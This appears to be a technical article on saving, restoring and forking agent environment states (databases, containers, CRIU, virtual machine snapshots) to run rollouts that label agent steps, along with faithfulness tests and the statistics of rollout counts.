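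In simulators such as WebShop and ALFWorld, the whole world is a set of variables inside one program, which the labeler can write to a file. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) save ALFWorld this way in *Branching Policy Optimization*, a training method that branches runs at selected steps. A copy of the simulator object may miss anything stored outside it, such as a random number generator that the whole program shares. Large data that never changes, such as WebShop's catalog of 1.18 million products, does not have to be saved with each state because all rollouts can read the same copy.

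An SQL database is as easy to handle as a search tool if the agent only reads from it. Once the agent writes to it, rolling back a transaction doesn't undo everything. In PostgreSQL, for example, the counter that issues new order numbers doesn't go back after a rollback. If the outcome check requires order number 1043 and the new order gets 1051, a correct rollout fails the check. Temporary tables and locks belong to a connection and disappear when it closes. A full copy of the database preserves the counters, but the labeler still has to make the copy when no transaction is open.

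Self-hosted web applications, like those in WebArena, are harder to save because their state is spread over several programs. The browser holds the page, the web server holds the session, the database holds the orders, and a queue may hold unsent mail. The labeler controls all of these programs and can save them, but must save them together. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, save entire containers for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Their copies include the browser's memory, its JavaScript data and the changed files, because screenshots or stored cookies alone would miss part of the page's state. When they restore a copy, they close its network connections so that each rollout opens new ones. On a ticketing site, for example, a live seat map would stop updating until the page reconnected.

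On a desktop, the agent may open any program, so no one can list in advance which files and processes will matter. The safest choice is to save the entire virtual machine, including its memory and disk. The labeler has to check that the copy contains both. Dong and colleagues point out that snapshots from Firecracker, a program that runs small virtual machines, capture memory, but the disk has to be copied separately. Even a complete copy of the machine doesn't include a document in cloud storage or a mailbox on a remote server.

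The labeler can't restore a live website. It can save the browser, but the server belongs to someone else, and other customers keep changing its data. For example, if another customer buys the last two adjacent seats, restoring a snapshot won't make them available again. Planarian handles remote services with compensating actions, which reverse earlier changes. For databases, it records the original rows in the same transaction that changes them, so it can restore them later.

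Compensation works only where the service offers a way to undo the change, and it may leave traces. A canceled order still appears in the account's history, and the confirmation email has already gone out. If the agent has changed both local files and a remote database, restoring only the files can make the two inconsistent. In Planarian's example, a data-cleaning agent updates a database and writes a report of its changes. After a local rollback, the report no longer matches the database. On a live site, rollout labels therefore make sense at most for browsing that changes nothing. For anything else, the labeler needs a self-hosted copy.

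### The dispute over containers

Researchers disagree about whether Docker containers, in which most coding agents work, can be restored to a saved state. Zainullina et al. (2025) classify them as non-serializable. If they are right, nobody can start several rollouts from the same container state, so rollouts can't label the steps of agents that work in containers.

Docker can save a running container through CRIU, a Linux tool that writes running processes to disk, but Zainullina and colleagues consider this unreliable. CRIU can't guarantee that it preserves shared memory or the channels through which processes communicate. SWE-agent may also start trees of background processes, which can get new process numbers and lose the link to their parent after a restore. Repeating the recorded actions in a fresh container instead is slow and may lead to a different state, since process scheduling,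 the current time and outside systems affect the result.

A year later, He and colleagues described agent sandboxes as "deterministic, snapshottable, and resumable from any intermediate state". The two groups disagree even though their setups were nearly the same. Both ran SWE-agent in Docker containers on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. He and colleagues save each container by copying its layer of changed files, which leaves out running processes. They formally assume that a restored state behaves like the original. They timed the snapshots but report no test of this assumption. Their trained agent solved 29.8% of the issues, compared with 24.0% for the same model trained only on whole runs. This suggests that the restored states were good enough to learn from, but it doesn't show that they were exact. Labeling one step requires more exact restoration than a training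 method that averages over thousands of steps.

SPROUT avoids having to save the machine's memory by restricting what the agent may do. The agent works in a small virtual machine, every command must finish before the agent can continue, and the harness forbids background processes. As a result, no process that the agent started is still running at the end of a turn, and everything that lasts is on disk. SPROUT then copies the whole disk, including packages installed outside the project folder, and stores the copy with the agent context from the same turn. To restore the state, it starts a fresh machine from the copied disk.

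SPROUT saves a state only after the last command in a turn has returned. A turn is one message from the model and may contain several commands. Partway through a turn, the model has already committed to the remaining commands, so there is no matching context from which it could choose differently. A labeler who follows this rule can score whole turns but not the individual commands in them. To label each command separately, the labeler has to limit the agent to one command per turn from the start.

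SPROUT's rule avoids the objection about background processes by not allowing any. As a result, an agent can't start a web server in one turn and test it in the next, although it can start, test and stop the server in a single command. The rule doesn't help browser agents, because the browser is itself a long-running process that keeps much of its state in memory.

To save running processes, Belayer uses CRIU, as do Chai and colleagues. Zainullina and colleagues considered CRIU unreliable. Zhou and colleagues accordingly limit their guarantee, which does not cover outside services, folders shared with the host machine, devices, or live connections to programs outside the checkpoint. Dong and colleagues add that copying a process is safe only if it has no long-lived outside connections, and the usual Python libraries for calling language models keep such connections open. DeltaBox moves them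 into a separate process. A labeler can avoid the problem by running the agent's loop outside the environment, so that the snapshot contains only the site or the code and the context is ordinary text.

Zainullina and colleagues' objection therefore holds for a container in which an agent may start any process, but it mostly does not apply when all lasting state is on disk. Between these two cases, whether it holds depends on whether the particular processes survive a restore, which the labeler has to test.

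### Keeping rollouts apart from the outside world

Labeling a twenty-step run with eight rollouts per state takes 160 rollouts, and each of them may buy tickets. If the site were connected to a real payment provider, the provider could charge the card 160 times. The rollouts will probably also include some actions the seed run never took, because the labeler deliberately samples them with randomness.

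The simplest protection is to block the network. Belayer assumes a sandbox that prevents all writes outside the container, and Liu and colleagues ran the coding tasks described above without a connection. Blocking the network suits software tasks if the labeler has installed the necessary packages beforehand. On the ticketing site, however, a blocked payment would make every rollout fail, so every label would be 0.

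If a task includes a payment, the labeler needs a stand-in for the payment provider, a small program that accepts the payment and replies in the same form as the real provider. If the site mails a login code, the agent needs a stand-in mailbox where it can read the code. The stand-ins keep records, such as which orders the agent has paid for. These records are part of the environment state, so each snapshot has to include them. If all rollouts shared one payment stand-in, the agent in the second rollout might find its order already paid.

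*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), on operating system support for agent exploration, describes a prototype that isolates only files and proposes a different method for outgoing actions. The system would hold them back until it decides whether to keep a branch, and discard them if it abandons the branch. A labeler never keeps a rollout, so the system would discard every outgoing action. This is enough for a confirmation email, because the agent can continue without an answer, but the agent needs an immediate reply to a payment, so payments still require a stand-in.

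Even when each rollout has its own copy of the site, one may affect another through something they still share, such as a cache or an account with a limit on the number of purchases. Rollouts can also affect each other through copied files. *Fork, Explore, Commit* lists the case of a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) whose target is an absolute path outside the branch. The copied link still points to the shared original, so one rollout may read or overwrite files that the others are using.

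Even with good isolation, infrastructure faults can look like part of the task. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an injected out-of-memory error appeared as an ordinary observation. The model treated it as a problem with the task and changed its next action, which hid the real bug. Injecting faults with a probability of 0.5% affected about 9% of the runs, because a fault has many chances to occur in a long run. A labeler should therefore check rollouts for infrastructure errors as well as crashes, and rerun any that contain them.

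### Testing whether a restore is faithful

The first test is to compare the environment just before saving with the environment just after restoring. Chai and colleagues wait until the restored container passes its health checks and can produce a screenshot, then compare observations and outcome-check results from before and after. They caution that agreement doesn't prove the two states are the same, or that they will develop the same way when outside services or delayed events are involved. The outcome check is a particularly weak comparison in the middle of a run, when it will usually return 0 both times because the task isn't finished. It is more useful to compare the data that the check reads, such as the order table, row by row.

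A test that compares everything exactly would raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues searched 248 recorded runs for states that matched an existing saved state. The full histories of commands and outputs matched in 2 runs, and the contents of all workspace files matched in 91. Details such as timestamps, process numbers and names of temporary folders made the histories differ even where the files were identical. A test should therefore compare files and database contents, and ignore fields that change on every run.

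A stronger test repeats a fixed sequence of actions, because some differences appear only when the environment keeps running. Zhou and colleagues ran three invented six-action sequences without interruption and recorded the final state of each. They then stopped the container at random times, restored the latest complete copy if there was one, ran the remaining actions, and compared the files and the program's memory with the recorded ones. They found no difference in 593 interrupted runs, but only 530 of these restored a saved state. The other 63 had no complete copy yet and started over.

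With no failure in 530 attempts, the true failure rate for these sequences is probably below about 0.6%. The actions covered open files, random numbers, 16 megabytes of program memory and many kinds of file changes. But the list doesn't include shared memory, channels between processes or trees of background processes, which are the features that worried Zainullina and colleagues. The test is good evidence for simple programs, but it doesn't answer their objection for complex ones.

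The seed run provides a fixed sequence of actions for testing a restore. A labeler can restore the state that followed action 11, repeat actions 12 to 20 without a model, and check whether the database ends up as it did originally. The labeler can also run the whole sequence twice from a fresh start, without a restore. Any difference between those two runs comes from the environment's own randomness. Repeating the restore test a day later shows whether anything in the state has expired, and buying the seats in one copy shows whether the purchase appears in another.

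The last test compares the labels with the outcomes of the seed runs, and it can catch a missing part of the state that nobody thought to check. The seed agent and the rollout policy must be the same model with the same settings, so that a seed run and its rollouts have the same chance of success after a given step. Over many seed runs, the average label after step 5 should then be close to the share of those runs that succeeded. With 100 seed runs that got past step 5 and eight rollouts from each, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.05. If the labels average 0.15 lower, the restore has probably lost something, or the rollouts have fewer steps left than the seed run had. Repeating the comparison after several steps narrows down the cause. On the ticketing site, a gap that first appears after the login step would point to the cookies or the server session.

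## Bringing a state back by replay, snapshot or fork

To start eight rollouts after step 11, a labeler can replay the recorded actions or load a snapshot. A fork starts several independent copies from one snapshot. Replay needs little special software but takes longer for later steps. Snapshots need more engineering, and each snapshot tool saves only some parts of the state, so the right tool depends on where the environment keeps its state.

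### Repeating the recorded actions

In a replay, a script resets the environment, executes the recorded actions in order without calling the model, and compares each observation with the recorded one. If they match, the rollout policy takes over with the recorded agent context. The labeler only has to store the actions and what the agent saw.

The search method in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) returns a web agent to earlier pages by replaying its actions. The browser's back button would be quicker, but it loses the scroll position and any text in forms. *Branch-and-Browse* (2025) shortens the replay by loading the closest earlier page with a saved web address and repeating only the actions after it. Loading the address alone would often miss steps such as filling in a form or switching tabs. *WebOperator* also jumps to a saved address, but it rebuilds the page in a second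 browser tab and abandons the attempt if a page differs from its saved copy.

A labeler can safely restore a state by opening its saved address only if the run has changed nothing on the server, because the server fills the page with its current data. If a labeler resets the ticketing site and opens the address of the cart, the cart is empty. If an earlier rollout has already bought the seats and nobody has reset the site, the page shows them as sold. In both cases the labeler has to reset the site and repeat every action that led to the state.

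In a twenty-step run, restoring the state after step 19 by replay means repeating nineteen actions, the state before it eighteen, and so on down to zero for the starting state, for a total of 190. With eight rollouts per state, each starting from its own replay, labeling the run takes 1,520 repeated actions.

Chai and colleagues compared replay with loading a saved container for agents that operate graphical interfaces. On MobileGym, a simulation of mobile apps, loading the container took 2.97 seconds and replaying ten steps took 15.7 seconds. On CUA-Gym-Hub, a set of computer-use tasks, the times were 3.21 and 11.3 seconds. The loading times don't include making the snapshot, which the labeler does once for all eight rollouts. If every action takes equally long, replay becomes slower than loading the container at the second action on MobileGym and at the third on CUA-Gym-Hub. At the MobileGym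 speeds, the 1,520 repeated actions would take about 40 minutes of environment time and 160 restores about 8 minutes.

A replay can also end in the wrong state. Chai and colleagues mention slow page loads, animations and timing as causes. If each action has a 1% chance of turning out differently, about 17% of nineteen-action replays will go wrong somewhere. Comparing observations with those from the original run catches only the differences that appear on the page. The script also repeats every side effect, so if the original run made a payment at step 15, every replay to a later state makes another.

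Replay is a reasonable choice for short runs in environments that always respond the same way, and for environments that the labeler can reset but can't copy.

### Copying or rewinding a database

A database dump is a file from which the server can rebuild the whole database. PostgreSQL's `pg_dump` program writes one while the server keeps running, and all the data in it come from a single moment. The dump includes the table definitions, the rows and the current values of the counters that number new orders, but not temporary tables or locks. The labeler makes a dump after each step and loads it into a fresh database for each rollout. Loading gets slower as the database grows, because the server has to insert every row and rebuild the indexes. PostgreSQL can also copy a database directly on the same server by using it as the template for a new one, but only while nobody else is connected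 to the original.

A savepoint is much faster. It marks a position inside an open transaction, and the server can undo everything after it. The labeler sets a savepoint after step 11, lets a rollout change the data, runs the outcome check, rolls back to it and starts the next rollout. The check has to use the same connection as the agent, since other connections can't read uncommitted changes.

Savepoints suit an agent that sends SQL directly over one connection and never commits. They don't work on a website like the ticketing site, where the server commits each order as the customer places it, because a savepoint disappears when its transaction ends. The rollouts also have to run one after another, and rolling back to the savepoint doesn't reset the order counter.

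Some databases can branch. *Planarian* names Neon, which adds branches to PostgreSQL, and Dolt, which lets users branch, revert and merge data much as Git does for code. Neon's branches use copy-on-write, so a new branch shares the original's data and stores only what changes afterwards. Each of the eight rollouts can then have its own database without a full copy.

### Copy-on-write file layers

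Docker applies copy-on-write to files. A container starts from an image, which is a stack of read-only layers containing the operating system and installed programs. Docker adds an empty writable layer on top. When a program changes a file from the image, the file system copies the file into the writable layer and changes only the copy. A snapshot therefore needs to save only the writable layer, and all rollouts can share the image.

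He and colleagues, who save SWE-bench containers in this way, timed the snapshots in all three of their environments.

| Environment | One snapshot | Average rollout | Snapshot as share of one rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 42 ms | 11.4 s | 0.4% |
| ALFWorld | 138 ms | 9.1 s | 1.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,920 ms | 182 s | 1.1% |

The last column follows from the other two. Since eight rollouts share each snapshot, saving a state adds well under 1% to the time spent on its rollouts. He and colleagues don't list restore times separately.

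A file snapshot loses everything in memory. If the agent changed folders and set variables in a shell that stays open between steps, the restored shell starts in the default folder without those variables. *TenonAgent* (2026), a system for running agents, saves only files, under much the same rules as SPROUT, and also requires any data that must last from one action to the next to be in designated folders. If a task breaks one of these rules, for instance by needing a background server, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox running instead of saving and rebuilding it.

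A copy of the writable layer also misses Docker volumes, which are folders that Docker mounts into the container from outside. The standard PostgreSQL and MySQL images keep their data in a volume, so a copy made with `docker commit` contains the database program but not the data.

Restoring usually means starting a new container, because Linux's standard layered file system sets its layers when it starts and can't swap them while programs have files open. Dong and colleagues put the restore time for a Docker commit and restart at 1 to 10 seconds.

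### Process checkpoints with CRIU

CRIU saves the state of running processes, which file snapshots lose. It pauses a group of processes and writes to disk their memory, process numbers, open files and pipes, and the point at which each thread stopped. To restore them, it creates processes with the same numbers, loads the memory and lets each thread continue from where it stopped.

CRIU records which files a process had open but doesn't save their contents, so it needs a file snapshot from the same moment. To restore both in Belayer, Zhou and colleagues create a new container from the original image, put the saved file layer in place and only then start the saved processes, because these resume immediately and would otherwise run with the wrong files.

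This combination is often the natural choice for browsers because they keep much of their state in memory. Chai and colleagues used it, with the container program Podman, for the restores they timed.

CRIU can't restore every process, so a labeler has to test the ones the task uses. It also needs elevated privileges on the machine, which a shared computing cluster may not grant. Each restored copy takes up its own full set of memory, including the parts that never change. In *BunshinRL*, which describes a system for running training rollouts, Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026) calculate that 256 parallel rollouts need 1 TB of memory at 4 GB per sandbox.

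### Snapshots of a whole virtual machine

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The program that runs it can pause it and save its memory, processor state and disk, including the operating system's own records. Huang and colleagues say that virtual machines isolate better than containers and suit tasks that need administrator rights, such as running containers inside the sandbox.

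The copy of a state is large. Dong and colleagues compared several methods of saving and restoring states by repeating the saves and restores recorded while coding agents searched for solutions to SWE-bench issues. Each search saved about 26 states and restored an earlier one about 28 times.

| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the clean files, then replay | 0.31 s, once per run | 14.2 s |
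| File copies with CRIU | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| Firecracker virtual machine with separate disk snapshots | 0.65 s | 2.57 s |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B (virtual machine) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox, one of the systems they compared. Restarting the agent program inside the sandbox and reloading its indexes took about 45% of the replay time. A labeler who runs the agent's loop outside the environment avoids that work, so replay takes about 8 seconds, still far slower than any other method in the table.

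All the virtual machines here saved only the memory that had changed since the previous snapshot, and they still took between half a second and about a second. Most of the restore time on E2B was spent waiting for the agent program to respond after the machine resumed.

### Forking from a frozen template

The Linux system call `fork()` duplicates a running process in a few milliseconds. The duplicate shares the original's memory, and Linux copies a piece of memory only when one of the two processes writes to it. DeltaBox uses this to make restores fast. A worker process in its sandbox carries out the agent's actions, and DeltaBox saves the worker's state in three steps.

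1. When an action has finished, the worker duplicates itself. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and keeps it in memory as a template of this state.
2. At the same moment, DeltaBox makes the current writable file layer read-only and puts a new empty layer on top.
3. While the language model generates the next action, CRIU writes the memory that has changed since the last save to disk. This copy serves as a backup if DeltaBox later removes the template to free memory.

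To restore a saved state, DeltaBox stops the current worker, switches to the template's file layers and duplicates the template. The new worker continues from the saved point. Dong and colleagues extended the layered file system to switch layers while programs are running, and each switch takes 0.19 ms.

DeltaBox saves a state in 10.83 ms on average, entirely while the model is generating, so the agent never waits for it. Restoring a state takes 1.86 ms from a template and 9.29 ms from the copy on disk. DeltaBox can also fork up to 64 workers from one template, at 0.55 to 5.1 ms each. Dong and colleagues tested complete forks by having each copy read back 64 MB of inherited memory, and DeltaBox was 10 to 25 times as fast as CubeSandbox and E2B.

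These times apply to workers with a single thread. The `fork()` call duplicates only the thread that calls it, so a program with several threads may crash or hang afterward. If other threads or child processes are still running, DeltaBox skips the template and relies on the CRIU copy. A browser usually runs many processes with many threads, so 1.86 ms is not a reliable estimate for web agents.

The copies are also less isolated from each other than separate virtual machines. DeltaBox runs all branches of a task inside one virtual machine and saves only the files in the task's repository folder, so the branches share the operating system and all other files. If one rollout changes a configuration file outside that folder, the change may affect the other seven, and their labels would then no longer be independent.

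DeltaBox's speed matters a lot for tree search, where the program may go back after one or two model calls. Saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total time on E2B and CubeSandbox and 1% to 2% on DeltaBox. A labeling job instead restores a state once and then runs a whole rollout from it, so a restore of 0.42 seconds adds about 0.2% to a SWE-bench rollout of 182 seconds. A labeler with slow rollouts therefore gains almost nothing from replacing a virtual machine with DeltaBox, and gives up some isolation.

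Saving memory is a better reason to fork. Eight copies of a browser from the same step have most of their memory in common, and a fork stores that part only once. Huang and colleagues built a fork for whole containers, including browsers and desktops. It briefly freezes the source container, rebuilds all its processes in a new one and shares the unchanged memory between them. With 256 parallel rollouts, CRIU's peak memory use was about 1.8 times that of the fork. The fork needs a custom Linux kernel module and a modified version of CRIU, so the labeler needs full control over the machine.

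*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by running the container on gVisor, a program that imitates the Linux kernel without special privileges, and forking everything inside it. In tests on agents that use chip-design software, copying a running session of the layout tool Innovus took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds for saving the design to files and loading it again. The parallel copies used 31% to 72% less memory. This comparison is with saving and reloading, so it doesn't show how the method would perform against CRIU. The gain would be much smaller for a small shell session that restarts in a second.

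### One version for local and remote state

The mechanisms above cover only what is inside the sandbox. Planarian also covers services outside it, if the agent reaches them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. In Planarian, a "statepoint" is one restorable version of files, processes and remote data.

To create a statepoint, Planarian holds back new commands and service calls and waits for the running ones to finish. It freezes the container, then saves the processes with CRIU and the files with ZFS, a file system that takes snapshots without copying data. It then records how many service calls the agent has made. The statepoint becomes valid only if every part succeeded.

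Planarian undoes changes to remote data with compensating actions instead of copying the data. A proxy between the agent and the service prepares these actions. For an SQL database, the proxy copies the affected rows before the agent's statement runs and records the keys of the new or changed rows afterwards. If the agent moves a booking to Saturday and adds a fee, the proxy can put the old booking back and delete the fee by its key. It rejects any request it can't undo. To return to an earlier state, Planarian stops the container, undoes the service calls made since then in reverse order, restores the files and then starts the processes.

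In 50 tasks on a PostgreSQL database, saving a statepoint with Planarian after each request added 3% to the completion time. In nine system-administration tasks in a terminal, Planarian added 1%, while Podman's full snapshots added 20%. Both tests replayed recorded agent runs, including the time the model had taken to answer, and Planarian saved much of the state during those waits.

Forked copies of the sandbox would all share one remote database, so Planarian doesn't let them use the service unless the service can branch its data. Without branches, the eight rollouts have to run one after another, with a rollback after each. The undo approach also assumes that nobody else changes the data in the meantime. If a labeler controls the database, it is simpler to run a separate copy of the database for each rollout. Planarian is more useful when the labeler can reach the service only through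 its interface.

### What the snapshots of one run take up

Consecutive states of a run are nearly the same. In the coding searches that Dong and colleagues analyzed, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files. A copy-on-write system stores the first state in full and then only the blocks that each step changed. Later snapshots share the stored copies of unchanged blocks.

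Suppose a sandbox has 2 GB of process memory and 10 GB of files, and the labeler saves its state before each of 20 actions. Twenty full copies take 240 GB. If the copies share unchanged blocks, then at the percentages above the files take 10 GB plus about 10 MB of changes, and the memory takes 2 GB plus 19 changes of about 0.24 GB each, for a total of about 17 GB. A browser probably changes more of its memory per step than a coding agent does, so the labeler should measure a few runs before buying disks.

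The size of the changes also depends on the file system. The standard layered file system copies a whole file when a program changes any part of it. If the ticketing site keeps its orders in a 1 GB database file, every snapshot that includes a new order may store that file again. File systems such as XFS can share unchanged blocks between copies of a file, and then one new order takes a few kilobytes.

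Snapshots that share data depend on each other. A snapshot that contains only changes can't be restored without the earlier ones, so deleting the state after step 8 would also make the states after steps 9 to 19 unusable. Restoring also gets slower as the chain of changes grows. Planarian therefore makes a full copy of the memory at regular intervals, and DeltaBox merges old changes in the background.

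For a twenty-step run, it is usually best to keep all twenty snapshots, one for each state that needs rollouts. The labeler can run the rollouts for the last state first and work backward. No other snapshot depends on the last one in the chain, so the labeler can delete it once its rollouts have passed the checks. A small copy of the final data that the outcome check reads is also worth keeping in case the check is wrong.

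Many actions of coding agents only read files. If space is short, DeltaBox can skip saving after these actions and repeat them when it restores a state. In one test, 77% of the saves followed read-only actions, so a similar twenty-step run would need about five full snapshots. The states after read-only actions still need their own rollouts because the agent has new information. DeltaBox treats an action as read-only only if every command in it is on a fixed list and none writes its output to a file. There is no equally simple rule for websites, where opening a page can start a seat hold.

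The other way is to save the state every few steps and replay the actions in between, as Huang and colleagues do. If the labeler keeps the starting state and the states after steps 5, 10 and 15, no rollout needs more than four repeated actions, and the total number of repeated actions for the run falls from 1,520 to 320. But the replays can drift, and the method takes only a few gigabytes less per run than saving every state, so it is worthwhile mainly for jobs with thousands of runs.

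To hide the delay, Huang and colleagues also run the replay while the model is working, and a labeler can do the same with any restore. The rollout policy needs only the saved context to choose its first action, so the environment can load while the model generates that action. If the restore then fails its checks, the labeler discards the action and starts that rollout again.

### Choosing a mechanism

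Among methods that save every part of the state, the one that uses the fewest resources is usually the right choice. In most labeling jobs, restoring a state one second faster is a poor reason to choose another method.

| Environment | Mechanism | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Search over a fixed set of documents | Save the agent context only | A live search engine may return other results later |
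| Simulator inside one program (WebShop, ALFWorld) | Write the simulator's state to a file | Random number generators outside the simulator object |
| SQL over one connection, no commits | Savepoint | Rollouts run one after another; counters don't go back |
| SQL with commits | Dump, template copy or branch for each rollout | Loading time for large databases |
| Coding tasks without background processes | Copy-on-write file layer | Docker volumes; variables in an open shell |
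| Coding tasks with running servers | File layer with CRIU, or a virtual machine if CRIU fails | Connections to programs outside the container |
| Self-hosted website and browser | File layers with CRIU for the browser and all servers, saved together | Saving while a page is still loading |
| Self-hosted website, runs of a few steps | Reset and replay | Drift; repeated payments |
| Desktop with arbitrary programs | Snapshot of the whole virtual machine | The snapshot has to include the disk |
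| Program with a large memory and a slow start | Fork of the running container | Kernel changes or gVisor; a new random seed for each copy |
| Remote service that allows undo | Planarian's statepoints | Rollouts run one after another unless the service can branch |
| Live website | Saved address and replay, for browsing that changes nothing | Prices and availability change between rollouts |

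## How many rollouts each step needs

Even when every rollout starts from a faithfully restored state, the results vary by chance, so the labeler has to choose N, the number of rollouts from each state. Published work uses small numbers. Xiong and colleagues ran five rollouts per action, Chen and colleagues eight per step, and Xi and colleagues 16. These are enough to detect an action that ruins a run, but far too few to measure a small difference between two reasonable actions.

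### The error in one label

Suppose the rollout policy succeeds with probability p from a given state. Each rollout is then like the flip of a biased coin that returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. One flip has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent flips add up, so the number of successes in N rollouts has variance Np(1 − p). The mean label is that number divided by N, which divides the variance by N². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the mean label and p:

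$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

| True chance of success p | N = 5 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.177 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.063 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.134 | 0.106 | 0.075 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.018 |

Halving the error in the estimate of a state's success rate p takes four times as many rollouts. The error is largest at p = 0.5, so eight rollouts give a much better estimate for a state where the agent almost always fails than for one where it succeeds about half the time.

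The labeler doesn't know p, and using the mean label in its place fails at the extremes. With no successes in eight rollouts, the formula would give an error of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this problem by including every value of p for which the observed label lies within z standard errors of p, and z = 1.96 gives a 95% interval. For eight rollouts, the interval is 0 to 0.32 with no successes and 0.22 to 0.78 with four. In the concert example, "Choose on seat map" succeeded in six of eight rollouts, which gives an interval of 0.41 to 0.93, and "Best available" succeeded in one, which gives 0.02 to 0.47.

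Two papers on mathematics measured how quickly such estimates settle by comparing small samples of rollouts with a larger pool. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) scores attempted solutions to research-level problems by a model's downstream performance when given them. With eight or more rollouts, the average deviation from the 64-rollout score stayed below 0.05. *ForkGRPO* (2026) trains diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes. On school mathematics problems, the average deviation from its 32-rollout estimates was 0.07 with eight rollouts and 0.06 with 16, and the paper recommends eight.

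These averages are better than the table's figures, probably because many of the states had true values close to 0 or 1. At p = 0.5, eight rollouts miss the true value by 0.14 on average. An average of 0.05 over all states is therefore a poor guide to the error on undecided states, where a label is most useful. The figures from *ForkGRPO* also need some caution, because the deviation fell by two thirds between four rollouts and eight, from 0.22 to 0.07. With independent coin flips, it would have fallen by about one third.

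### Telling two actions apart

Two mean labels each have their own error, and the variance of their difference is the sum of the two variances. A common standard for a comparison is a 5% two-sided test with 80% power. This means that the test reports a difference between equal actions 5% of the time and finds a real difference 80% of the time. The true gap then has to be about 2.8 standard errors of the difference: 1.96 to pass the test, and another 0.84 so that four out of five measured gaps pass it. Solving for the number of rollouts per action gives

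$$N\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

A slightly different version of the formula uses the pooled variance for the test and gives the higher numbers below.

| True success rates of the two actions | Rollouts needed for each action |
|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 12 to 15 |
| 0.75 and 0.50 | 55 to 58 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 385 to 388 |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | about 1,560 |

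Few labeling jobs can run as many rollouts as the lower half of this table requires, since each one is another run of the agent. A labeler who only wants to pick the better action may need fewer, because getting the order right more often than not is easier than reaching a significant difference. With eight rollouts each, an action with a 0.6 chance of success gets more successes than one with a 0.5 chance about 56% of the time, ties 18% of the time, and gets fewer 25% of the time. Picking the worse action lowers the chance of success by only 0.1. When the chances are 0.75 and 0.25, the worse action comes out ahead less than 1% of the time with eight rollouts each.

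Finding the step where a run went wrong is harder, because the labeler looks at many differences and picks the largest. Suppose the chance of success in a twenty-step run stays at one half until the last action, so no earlier step matters. With eight rollouts per state, the mean label will still drop by 0.5 or more between two neighboring states in about 54% of such runs. The booking example had a drop of 0.5, from 0.75 to 0.25 at "Cancel booking". If every state had a true value of one half, chance alone would produce a drop that large in about 18% of runs as long as the booking example. The drop is believable mainly because canceling the booking also looks like a mistake.

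The labeler can check the drop with little compute by restoring the states on either side of it and running perhaps 15 new rollouts from each. The original eight don't count, because they raised the suspicion and so can't also confirm it. If the true values are 0.75 and 0.25, the new rollouts will usually show the drop.

Requiring a fixed margin filters out most chance differences but misses many real ones. In the household tasks, Xiong and colleagues required the expert's action to succeed in at least three more of its five rollouts than the agent's action. If both actions have a 0.5 chance of success, the expert's action meets this condition 5.5% of the time. A mistake that lowers the chance from 0.75 to 0.25 goes undetected 47% of the time.

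### What an any-success label measures

The any-success label is 0 only if every rollout fails, which happens with probability (1 − p) to the power N. The chance that an action gets a 1 is therefore

$$P(\text{label}=1)=1-(1-p)^N$$

| True chance of success p | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
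| 50% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

More rollouts bring the mean label closer to the action's chance of success, p, but they push the any-success label toward 1 whenever p is above zero. The meaning of an any-success label therefore depends on the number of rollouts, N. With eight rollouts, an action gets a 1 at least half the time if p is above about 8%, and with 16 rollouts that threshold falls to about 4%. A data set shouldn't mix any-success labels made with different N, because they aren't comparable.

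Xi and colleagues used the any-success label with 16 rollouts per action as a baseline for their own labeling method in WebShop, in BabyAI (moving objects in a grid world) and on school mathematics problems. With 16 rollouts, the best click on a shopping page and a click from which the agent recovers in one attempt out of twenty would both get a 1 more often than not.

The label is suitable for checking whether success is still possible. A labeler might want to find the action that the agent can't undo, such as "Confirm cancellation" in the booking example, or to avoid running more rollouts from the hopeless part of a run. One success shows that success is still possible, if the outcome check is sound, but it takes many failures to show that success is unlikely. If an action leaves a 10% chance of success, all 16 rollouts will still fail 19% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance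 is below 5%, the labeler needs 59 failures in a row.

Chen and colleagues' threshold label doesn't drift toward 1 as N grows if the threshold rises in proportion to N, but it is unstable for actions near the threshold. If the label is 1 for at least four successes in eight rollouts, an action with a 50% chance of success per rollout gets the label 1 about 64% of the time and 0 otherwise.

### Why the best of several actions looks too good

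Suppose the labeler tries four actions from the same state with eight rollouts each, and all four have a true value of 0.5. On average, the highest of the four mean labels will be about 0.68 and the lowest about 0.32. The action with the highest label seems to have an advantage of 0.18, and a training pair made from the actions with the highest and lowest labels shows a gap of 0.36, although all four actions are equally good. Each label is right on average, but choosing an action because its label is high introduces an error, since the highest label usually comes from lucky rollouts.

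The overestimate shrinks slowly with more rollouts. With 16 rollouts per action, the highest-scoring of the four equal actions still appears to have a value of about 0.63. The overestimate grows with more candidate actions. With ten equal actions and eight rollouts each, the highest-scoring one appears to have a value of about 0.77. Greedy search repeats this choice at every step.

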